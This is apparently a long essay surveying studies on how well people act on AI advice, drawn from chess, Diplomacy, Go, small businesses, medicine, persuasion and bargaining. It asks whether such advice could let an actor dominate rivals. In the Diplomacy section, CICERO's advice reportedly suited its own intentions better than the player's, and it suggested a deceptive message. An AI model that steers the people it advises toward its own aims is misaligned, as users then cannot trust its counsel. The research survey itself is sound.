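Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, formed chess teams of one strong program and one weak one. The strong program was usually Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The weak one was Maia, which imitates human players rated about 1100, roughly the bottom fifth on a popular chess website.

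The teams played two games. In one, a coin flip before each move decided which partner made it, and the partners couldn't consult. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chose which piece of that type to move and where. Hand and brain is closer to advice, because the weak partner makes every move.

Hamade and colleagues then built programs to suit Maia. One looked two moves ahead (one by each side), considered every way the coin could fall and used a model of Maia to predict its choices. In the coin-flip game, this program and Maia scored 66.5% against Leela and another copy of Maia. In ordinary chess against Leela, it scored only 14%. Another program planned ahead using only Maia's judgement. It scored 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team scored about 60% in the hand-and-brain game.

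Leela did badly as a partner because its best moves often need a follow-up that only a very strong player would find. If the coin then gives the next move to Maia, the team may be worse off than if Leela had played a simpler move. In the coin-flip games, each of Leela's own moves reduced its team's winning probability by an average of 1.16 percentage points, and each of its partner's moves reduced it by 4.21. For the program that looked ahead, the average loss was 0.21 points larger on its own moves (1.37) but 0.84 points smaller on its partner's (3.37).

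Some of the advantage came from setting traps. The program chose positions that the opposing Maia would misplay, which raised the average loss from that Maia's next move by about 1.4 points. In the hypothetical case, rivals also rely on fallible people, so a superhuman adviser could favour plans that the rival's officials were likely to answer badly, even if a countermeasure existed in principle.

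Leela helped Maia surprisingly little in hand and brain. Maia alone took about 40% of the points against Maia with Leela naming the pieces, but practically none against Leela itself. But naming one of six types of piece conveys less than three bits of information, even less than the five-bit answers that Armstrong and O'Rourke considered for a safe oracle. An adviser that could name the whole move and explain it would presumably help much more.

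The adviser also needs to know whom it is advising. Hamade and colleagues tested the look-ahead program with imitations of 23 individual players, but gave it only a general model of people with similar ratings. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it was still clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. When they replaced Maia with a program of similar strength but a very different style, the programs built for Maia lost. No human took part in any of these games, so they show that a stronger adviser can be less useful to a weaker partner, but not how large the effect would be with people.

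### Advice that people follow only some of the time

Unlike Maia, which had no choice about whether to follow its partner, a minister can reject advice, and this can make even perfect advice harmful. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) analyse a person who follows a recommendation with probability θ at each step and otherwise does what they would have done anyway.

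In their main example, the usual route is worth 0.5. The recommended route is worth 0.55, but it passes through an unfamiliar situation in which the person's usual habits lead to disaster. With their figures, the expected value is

0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

A person who always follows the advice gets 0.55. One who follows it half the time gets 0.275, and even one who follows it nine times in ten gets 0.455, which is less than with no advice. The recommendation is worth giving only if the person will follow it more than 95% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any level of compliance below 100%, the best plan is arbitrarily worse than no advice in some problems.

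An adviser can avoid this damage if it knows how likely people are to comply. It can then recommend the plan that works best given their lapses, which in the worst case is what they already do. For the submarine project, this might mean a less sensitive network that the navy could run with its existing routines. The holder would be safer but would lose some of the adviser's superiority, most of all on the boldest plans. The holder also might not know how well its staff comply until a project is under way.

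### Human players with advice in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics than chess is. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territories that count as points. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's program CICERO plays at a superhuman level overall, although earlier research found that people still communicate better. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) turned CICERO into an adviser that suggested moves and messages to human players and updated its suggestions as they negotiated.

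The experiment covered 12 games and 41 players, including veterans and novices who had never played before. On each turn, the researchers randomly gave each player move advice, message advice, both or neither. Novices accepted 32.6% of the move advice and 6.3% of the message advice, while veterans accepted 6.4% and 3.4%.

These rates understate how much the players used the advice. Many rewrote suggested messages in their own words, and the moves novices first chose already matched 80% of the adviser's on average. Other players had good reasons to refuse. One player, as Italy, had captured Warsaw from Russia, and the adviser suggested a message to Russia feigning ignorance. The player instead asked Turkey for support and kept the city. Experienced players complained that the move advice was short-sighted about alliances, and Gu and colleagues suspect that it suited CICERO's intentions better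 than the player's.

Gu and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the points each player gained or lost per turn, controlling for the player's experience, the power they controlled and how long the game had lasted. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 points per turn, or one point every 20 turns. Players did best with both kinds of advice, while message advice alone was associated with slightly worse results. Gu and colleagues conclude that advice raised novices to the veterans' level. In the five games where novices received both kinds, only one novice was eliminated, and the novices in the other four games finished with more territory than they started with.

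There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The model, as described, adds the effect of advice to the effect of experience, so it apparently assumes that advice helps novices and veterans equally. Turns in the same game also depend on one another, so the 1,070 player turns contain much less information than 1,070 independent observations would. Still, the random assignment is a strength, and it is striking that so many beginners survived when three or four players are usually eliminated in each game.

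CICERO, playing for itself, won eight of the 12 games. This may reflect how many seats it had rather than a disadvantage of leaving the moves to people. If each of the 41 people played once and CICERO took every other seat, it had 43 of the 84 seats and would have won about six games if all players were equally good. It would have won eight or more by chance about one time in five.

Research on other tasks supports the same ordering more firmly. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI help improved human performance on average, but people and AI together did not on average beat the better of the two alone. An advice-only actor needs to beat rivals who have no such adviser, not the adviser itself, so the improvement over unaided people is the more relevant result, at least until those rivals have capable autonomous agents.

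### Learning from superhuman play

People might follow advice better once they understand it. Go provides the longest record of experts learning from superhuman programs. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Shin, Kim and colleagues later used another superhuman program to judge over 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, 2023). The quality of play hardly changed for the first 66 years and then rose substantially.

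The players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice, and it rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence. Professionals also began to try new moves earlier in the game.

But professional Go players learned little from watching a superhuman player. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examines 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. For 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee, they could study its games but not its reasoning, and they barely improved. They improved markedly after October 2017, when free programs began to show the winning chances of each possible move and the likely replies. Players who had no access to these programs because of military service did not improve.

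The three researchers attribute the gains to the programs' visible reasoning. But the free programs also let players ask about positions they chose, and the comparison can't separate the two benefits. An advice-only actor would have both. The gains were confined to the first 50 moves, with no clear improvement in moves 51 to 140. The middle of a Go game is more complicated than the opening and varies more from game to game, and most government decisions are similarly complicated and varied.

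Understanding advice also takes time. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) notes that even elite grandmasters spend hours turning a chess engine's analysis into plans a human can use. A ministry would have to include similar work in its conversion time.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people chess concepts that AlphaZero had but that were missing from human games. They searched AlphaZero's internal workings for these concepts and kept those that another AI system could learn. Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on some of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

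The percentages imply that each grandmaster was given only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain was one more correct answer. Together the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. When the grandmasters failed, they had often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chosen another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players fell back on more familiar strategies even after learning the concept. A general might likewise understand an unfamiliar plan and still choose a familiar one.

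Language models can now put an engine's strategy into words. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave 30 students chess puzzles with and without such descriptions. They scored each student by the estimated chance of winning from the final position. The best possible score was 0.722.

| Opponent's replies | Students without advice | Students with the model's description | Share of the gap to the best score closed |
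|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's first choice | 0.452 | 0.604 | 56% |
| The reply, out of three, that the student handled worst | 0.437 | 0.513 | 27% |

The description helped only about half as much when the opponent didn't reply as expected. A language model that read the same descriptions achieved the full 0.722 against the expected replies, so the descriptions contained enough information to play perfectly, but the students couldn't use all of it. In a real contest a player could ask for new advice after every surprise, which would help a ministry with weeks to respond more than a ship's captain with minutes.

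Once people have learned a superhuman strategy, they can sometimes pass it on without the machine. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses for larger rewards later. Only one of the 600 people in all-human groups discovered it. Another 15 groups included three machine players in the first of five generations, and each new generation could learn from the one before. People in nine of those groups were still using the strategy in the last generation.

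Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that such a discovery spreads if it is hard for people to find, possible for them to learn and clearly better than what they already do. Their participants could see the average scores of five randomly chosen players from the previous generation before deciding whom to copy, and 90% of the first learners chose a machine. Participants could therefore easily check how good the advice was, whereas officials weighing an unfamiliar strategy for dealing with a rival would have no past scores to consult.

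Easy access to answers can also make people learn less. Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues ran a 12-week chess course for 216 club members, as Glessmer (2026) describes. Some received only automatic tips, while others could also ask the program to show them the best move. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, players who could ask whenever they liked improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* adds that the players who could ask knew they were relying on the program too much but asked for more and more help. An advice-only actor whose staff came to rely on its adviser in this way would be vulnerable if a rival cut off or sabotaged the adviser.

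### What games leave out

In one respect, game experiments probably underestimate what superhuman advice could add. The rules of chess never change, and both players know them. Outside games, the adviser's best suggestion may be something the people it advises didn't realise was possible, such as finding submarines with buoys that are already in the water.

The game experiments overestimate how quickly superhuman advice would take effect, because the players don't have to build anything. A chess player who accepts a suggestion to move a rook only has to move it. Even the worst partner in these experiments completed every move it chose, but a navy that accepts a good sensor design may still fail to build a working sensor.

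Diplomacy at least requires players to persuade others, but only the six other players. They can't recruit allies from outside the game, bribe a rival's engineers or borrow money from a bank. They also don't have to persuade their own side, since armies and fleets always obey orders.

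## Field trials of people who receive expert advice and must act on it

A shopkeeper who accepts good advice, unlike a chess player, may still have to find a supplier, raise money and win over customers. Several research teams have given advice to randomly chosen people with practical work to do and compared them with people who received none.

### Small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave AI advice to Kenyan business owners and tracked their revenue and profits. They recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls.

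The 322 owners in the treatment group could send unlimited WhatsApp messages to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The researchers told it to act as a business mentor, offer three to five practical suggestions per question and avoid expensive ideas. The other 318 owners received links to business training guides. Only one owner mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business.

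The adviser made no detectable difference on average. In surveys over the next two months, monthly profits averaged about 26,000 Kenyan shillings in both groups. But among owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among the more successful owners, the adviser may have improved performance by over 15%. The estimated loss is more certain than the estimated gain because results varied much more among the successful businesses.

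The weaker owners didn't ask worse questions. Among owners who used the adviser, the median number of messages was nine in the weaker half and eight in the stronger half, and both halves received a median of 15 pieces of advice. In their 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues also trained a program to predict which half an owner belonged to. It did no better than chance, whether it used the owner's questions or the adviser's answers.

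The weaker and stronger halves of the owners acted on different advice. In the weaker half, 41% of owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. Access to the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. A discount that brings in no extra customers reduces revenue. Successful owners with the adviser made more distinctive changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe or finding another source of power for blackouts. Their descriptions contained about a fifth more rare words, such as "peanut" and "headphones", than those of successful owners without it.

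Otis and colleagues reproduce two of the conversations in full. In one, a milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and had lost customers. The adviser's suggestions included smaller quantities, bulk discounts and, later, other dairy products. The seller couldn't find a reliable supplier for the new products, customers disliked them, and the yogurt failed. The adviser then proposed making cheese and delivering milk.

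A fast-food owner from the stronger half objected to the adviser's first suggestions because unusual dishes would cost more and the customers had little money. The adviser suggested cheaper versions, including local ingredients and paper loyalty cards, and the owner then asked about the risks of changing the menu. Unlike the milk seller, who learned of the problems from customers, this owner found some of them before spending any money, though two conversations can't establish a pattern.

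The same advice can help some people and harm others, depending on which suggestions they follow. Suppose half of an adviser's suggestions would raise a business's profits by 20% and the other half would cut them by 20%. An owner who chooses a good suggestion three times in four gains 10% on average, while one who chooses a good suggestion once in four loses 10%. If the two kinds of owner are equally common, the average effect is zero. If nine suggestions in ten were good, even an owner who chose at random would gain 16% on average. A superhuman adviser would presumably make fewer bad suggestions, so its users would depend less on choosing well.

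*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026) attributes the difference between the two halves to judgement, saying that weaker performers couldn't filter out generic or misleading advice. That is plausible, but the trial can't separate the effect of judgement from that of money. The researchers randomised access to the adviser but not the owners' earlier success, and successful owners probably had more cash for a new product. Owners also reported their own profits, and two months may be too short for some investments to pay off.

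### Information lost between a model and its user

People can also lose the benefit of good advice before they try to carry it out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants had to name the conditions they considered relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

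Some participants consulted one of three language models. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who consulted the models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of doing so. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

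| Cases in which a relevant condition was named (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| By the model, in conversation with a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| By the user, in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

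More of the loss came after the model had given a correct answer. When the three models talked with users, their average success rate at naming a relevant condition fell by a little over a quarter, to about 69% of conversations. Users' final answers were right at most about half that often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

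The model that did worst alone, Command R+, was the most likely to name a relevant condition in conversation. The differences between models in conversation were small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the most knowledgeable model was also the most useful. Leela, the strong chess program, was likewise a poor partner for a weak one.

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient in place of the human participants and consult the same advisers. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. The human participants were therefore a large part of the problem. An advice-only actor can train its staff to ask better questions and listen more carefully, but it still has to rely on them to consult the adviser.

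A ministry's staff would probably do better than these participants, who received £2.25 each and weren't really ill. The staff could ask follow-up questions for weeks and have specialists read the answers. One participant crudely checked the advice by withholding a symptom and later using it to test the model's diagnosis. But a ministry would also have far more to explain. A description of a navy's crews, budgets and faulty equipment would not fit on one page, as a medical scenario does, and much of that knowledge may never have been written down.

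### Consultants in Indian textile mills

Advice worked much better in an earlier trial with human advisers. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants at large Indian textile firms. The new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and the plants held less stock. Within three years the firms had opened more plants.

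The consultants spent a month diagnosing each plant's problems and then four months helping its managers put the recommendations into practice. The control plants received only the diagnosis. The 17% therefore largely measures the effect of the extra help, and gives little evidence of what a written list of recommendations would have done by itself.

Even so, Bloom and colleagues concluded that lack of information was the main reason the firms hadn't adopted these profitable practices earlier. This supports the first premise of the case for dominance, that actors mainly lack good answers. The practices were ordinary, such as recording defects and maintaining machines on schedule, so a firm could gain a great deal from advice far below the superhuman level.

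The benefits lasted. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years later the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants in the practices they used. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study.

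That pattern would suit an advice-only actor, which wants its own organisation to learn quickly and its rivals to learn slowly. But the trial gives a reason to doubt that better management leads to dominance. According to the 2013 paper, badly managed firms survived because limits on managers' time seemed to stop better-managed firms from expanding and displacing them.

### Why the mills gained and the small businesses didn't

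One likely explanation is that the consultants helped during the work. A consultant on the factory floor can see that a manager has misunderstood a recommendation, or that a stockroom is too full for anyone to count the stock. The Kenyan adviser received only what owners typed, and the milk seller reported the failed yogurt only after trying to sell it.

Repetition probably mattered as well. A mill weaves cloth every day, so its managers can see within weeks whether a change has reduced defects, and they keep benefiting from it afterwards. A shopkeeper who adds a new product may get one chance before the money runs out. A plan for dominance would include repeated tasks, such as making thousands of sensors, and tasks a government could attempt only once, such as a surprise attack or a coup.

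Large organisations can also spread the time spent learning a practice over more work. Suppose it takes 200 hours of work to introduce a practice that raises output by 17%. A mill with 300 workers gains the equivalent of 51 hours of work in every hour it operates, so it makes up the 200 hours in about four hours. A person working alone gains 0.17 hours per hour and needs nearly 1,200 hours, or more than half a year of 40-hour weeks. By this measure, a state is in a far better position than a small faction.

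These explanations are hard to test against one another because the trials also differed in country, trade and type of adviser. A better test would give the same advice to similar firms and vary only how much help they got carrying it out.

### Novices in a laboratory

Lack of physical skill is another possible obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in the summer of 2025. They worked on biology tasks without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the rest to have only the internet.

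Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. With only nine successes, the trial could have missed anything short of a very large effect, so it doesn't show that the models were useless.

AI helped much more when novices could do the whole task on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the laboratory participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle for the laboratory novices, and the trial doesn't show how they would have done with consistently correct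 advice.

Trials in education also suggest that AI helps more when its answer is most of the finished work. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 students in which access to ChatGPT improved a written assignment. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 students at an American university. Comparing sections of the same course, it estimates that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities. A ministry can use a computer program or a speech almost as soon as the adviser has written it, but the adviser can't do its sailors' training for them.

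### What a better adviser could change

The AI systems in these trials were all far from superhuman, and they are now old. The Kenyan owners used a model from 2023, the medical participants used models available in 2024, and the laboratory novices used models from mid-2025. Newer systems are far more capable, but Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would produce better results with real users. Anderson (2026) registered a trial of an AI mentor for business owners in Kampala, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, but the registration does not yet include results.

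A superhuman adviser could probably fix much of what went wrong in the medical trial. Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. An adviser that asked well might name the right condition in 95% of conversations instead of 69%. If users still passed on only half of its correct answers, they would be right about 48% of the time. If the adviser also gave one clear answer that 90% of users accepted, they would be right about 86% of the time, so most of the improvement would come from the clearer answer.

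A superhuman adviser could help the milk seller in similar ways. Before suggesting yogurt, it could ask about cold storage, spare cash and what customers had bought. It could then recommend selling ten pots before ordering a hundred, so the seller could test the advice without spending much. It could also allow for the seller's weaknesses, as the best chess partners did for Maia's.

Money is harder to provide through advice. Owners at the lower end of the Kenyan sample made a profit of about 2,650 shillings (roughly $15) a month. An adviser could suggest a cheaper plan or help with a loan application, but a lender would have to approve the loan. This limit would matter much more to a faction or a small company than to a state, which can levy taxes and borrow far more.

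Skill takes practice, even with perfect instructions. An adviser that could watch a trainee could shorten the training by pointing out each mistake, but a welder would still need time to learn to make a sound joint. The holder could avoid some of this delay by hiring people who already had the skill. A government could probably find experienced welders, but nobody would have experience with a technology the adviser had just invented.

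Staffing may be the main limit for a large state. The state could copy the Indian trial by sending teams into its factories and shipyards to help people follow the adviser's instructions and report what went wrong. Suppose a team of six needs five months at each site and the project involves 1,000 sites. Fifty teams would take 100 months, longer than any plausible lead. To finish in ten months, the state would need 500 teams, or 3,000 people, all of whom would know something about the project.

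## Studies of persuasion, bargaining and coalitions

An advice-only actor can hire welders, but it needs other people's consent to win a majority of voters or secure a neighbouring state's neutrality. A superhuman adviser might be unusually good at suggesting what to say to get that consent. In most experiments on this, the AI talks to people directly, which an advice-only actor can't arrange, so the few experiments with human speakers are the most relevant.

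### What makes AI persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

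Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive. They moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The fact-heavy conversations also contained more false claims, but these don't seem to explain the effect, because telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. An honest adviser would therefore probably lose little persuasiveness by keeping to the truth, as long as it had enough true things to say.

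Knowing about the listener helped little, adding only 0.43 points. A smaller experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had suggested a larger benefit. Its 900 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, politics and other personal details, the odds of the opponent moving towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between people. That is about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The paper first reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the personal details than without them, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) identified an error in that comparison, and the difference is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages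 were not clearly better than a generic one.

Larger models persuade better, but the gains are modest. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, ten times as much training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. At that rate, another ten points would take about two million times as much compute. Size is not the only way to improve, since two versions of the same model with different post-training differed by 3.5 points. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold for a superhuman system.

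### Human speakers with an AI coach

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts in typed conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
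|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Then 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

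That lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human limits on reply length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, so its advantage apparently came from saying more. A human speaker working from its advice would lose most of that advantage.

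However, the debaters consulted the tool before their conversations rather than during them, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting. A campaign worker who pasted the adviser's replies into a chat could presumably do as well as the AI. People also speak faster than they type. At 150 words a minute, a speaker with an earpiece could say about 238 words in 95 seconds, not far short of the AI's 294. Nobody in these experiments tried this, and speakers might refuse to repeat the adviser's words, just as the Diplomacy players usually rejected CICERO's suggested messages.

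An actor could also publish what the adviser writes. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than its message. The message alone therefore had about 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation, and a politician could send it to millions of people.

A leader usually needs people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in total. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra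 signatures came mainly from people who already did. An adviser might therefore help a leader mobilise followers without converting many opponents. But signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, so the result is weak evidence of whether soldiers would join a coup.

### Winning an election

Winning an election would give a faction much of what it lacks, including an army and the power to tax. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had voters talk to an AI that favoured one of the two leading candidates in a presidential or national election. In the United States in 2024, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters moved about 10 points. These shifts are larger than those from typical video advertisements.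 However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

The effects also fade. About a third of the shift in the election experiments remained after more than a month, similar to the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for GPT-4o after one month. In the 2026 comparison with experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that relied on human speakers would have to do most of its persuading shortly before the vote.

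Suppose a party expects to lose by 48% to 52% in a country with 30 million voters. It needs just over 2% of all voters, or about 600,000 people, to switch to its side. If one conversation in 20 with an opposing voter changes a vote, the party needs about 12 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, the typical length in the main expert comparison, that is 2.8 million hours of talking, which would take 20,000 volunteers 28 days at five hours a day. A large party could manage that, but a small faction probably couldn't. Neither could count on 12 million opponents agreeing to talk for 14 minutes.

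The adviser could save many of those hours by finding the voters most likely to switch. It might help more by recommending a popular policy or an alliance with a smaller party, since one decision by a candidate can reach every voter. None of these experiments tests such advice. Opponents can also prepare voters to resist persuasion. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a short exercise in which people played the part of a language model in training cut their odds of being persuaded by AI by 42%.

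Even a landslide gives the winner only one country. It would still have to bargain with the others, or overcome them.

### Why bargaining skill has a ceiling

Suppose a buyer will pay up to 100 for a machine and the seller will take as little as 60. These limits are called their reservation values. If they agree on a price p, the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 60. The two gains always add up to 40, so perfect advice is worth at most 40 to either side.

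Bargaining advice is usually worth less than the full gap between the two sides' limits, because people without advice still make deals. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 and a seller would accept as little as 60. If they would have settled on 80 without advice, a perfectly advised buyer could gain only another 20. If a quarter of such talks would have broken down, the unadvised buyer would gain 15 on average (0.75 × 20), so perfect advice could add up to 25 (40 − 15). In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators settled near the midpoint between the two sides' limits, at about $230,000 when the seller's minimum was $225,000. An unusually skilled buyer could have saved only about $5,000 more.

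Pride further limits what the buyer can gain. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers of less than a fifth of the total. If the seller insists on a fifth of the 40, the lowest price they will accept is 68, and the buyer can gain at most 32.

The adviser can raise the most the buyer could gain by changing what happens if talks fail. If it designs a substitute for the machine that costs the buyer's competitors less, the seller may lose other customers and become willing to accept 45, which raises the buyer's possible gain to 55. Threats work in a similar way, which may be why they depend so much on circumstances. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites earlier research which found that expressing anger won concessions only when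 the other side had poor alternatives. A government with new weapons could therefore extract far more than one with only a better negotiator, but that power would come from the weapons, which people would first have to build.

No state is likely to bargain away its independence if it expects to do better by refusing. An advice-only actor can't gain dominance through negotiation unless it can make refusal very damaging to the states that refuse, and in that case it already has much of the power it wants.

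### Larger shares and better deals

Negotiators can also find deals that benefit both sides. Suppose a military base is worth 10 to one state and 3 to another, while lower tariffs are worth 2 to the first and 8 to the second. If they compromise halfway on each issue, the first gains 6 and the second gains 5.5. If the first gets the base and the second gets the tariffs, they gain 10 and 8. The adviser might find an exchange like this that the diplomats had missed, but it also leaves the second state better off, which helps the first if the two are allies and may hurt it if they are rivals.

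In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), better negotiators mostly gained a larger share of each deal. AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees, some using a stronger model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. Employees with the weaker model rated their deals as fair as those with the stronger model did. A holder might likewise be able to take a little more in many separate negotiations without alarming anyone. However, the items in the study were cheap, and the employees did not negotiate for themselves.

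Human negotiators can benefit from AI advice in both ways. The podcast *Why AI gives negotiators 48% better outcomes even without trust* describes an experiment with senior executives. Buyers did about 48% better when only they had a language model, and sellers about 40% better. When both sides had one, their joint gains were 84% higher than when neither did. If the 48% referred to the buyer's gain in the machine example, that gain would rise from 20 to 29.6, still well below the ceiling of 40. These results are encouraging for an advice-only actor because humans did the negotiating, but the podcast gives too little detail to judge how large the effect would be elsewhere.

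In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from advice. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them, but not what they were worth to the others. Everyone in a group had access to the same AI, which recommended moves in one game, commented on the player's own plan in another and played for them in a third. Players could ignore it on any turn. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the maximum joint gain, while in simulations groups of only AI agents achieved 59.5%.

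| What the AI could do | Change in joint gain (percentage points) | p-value, adjusted for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a move | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Comment on the player's plan | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| Play for the person | 8.4 | 0.10 |

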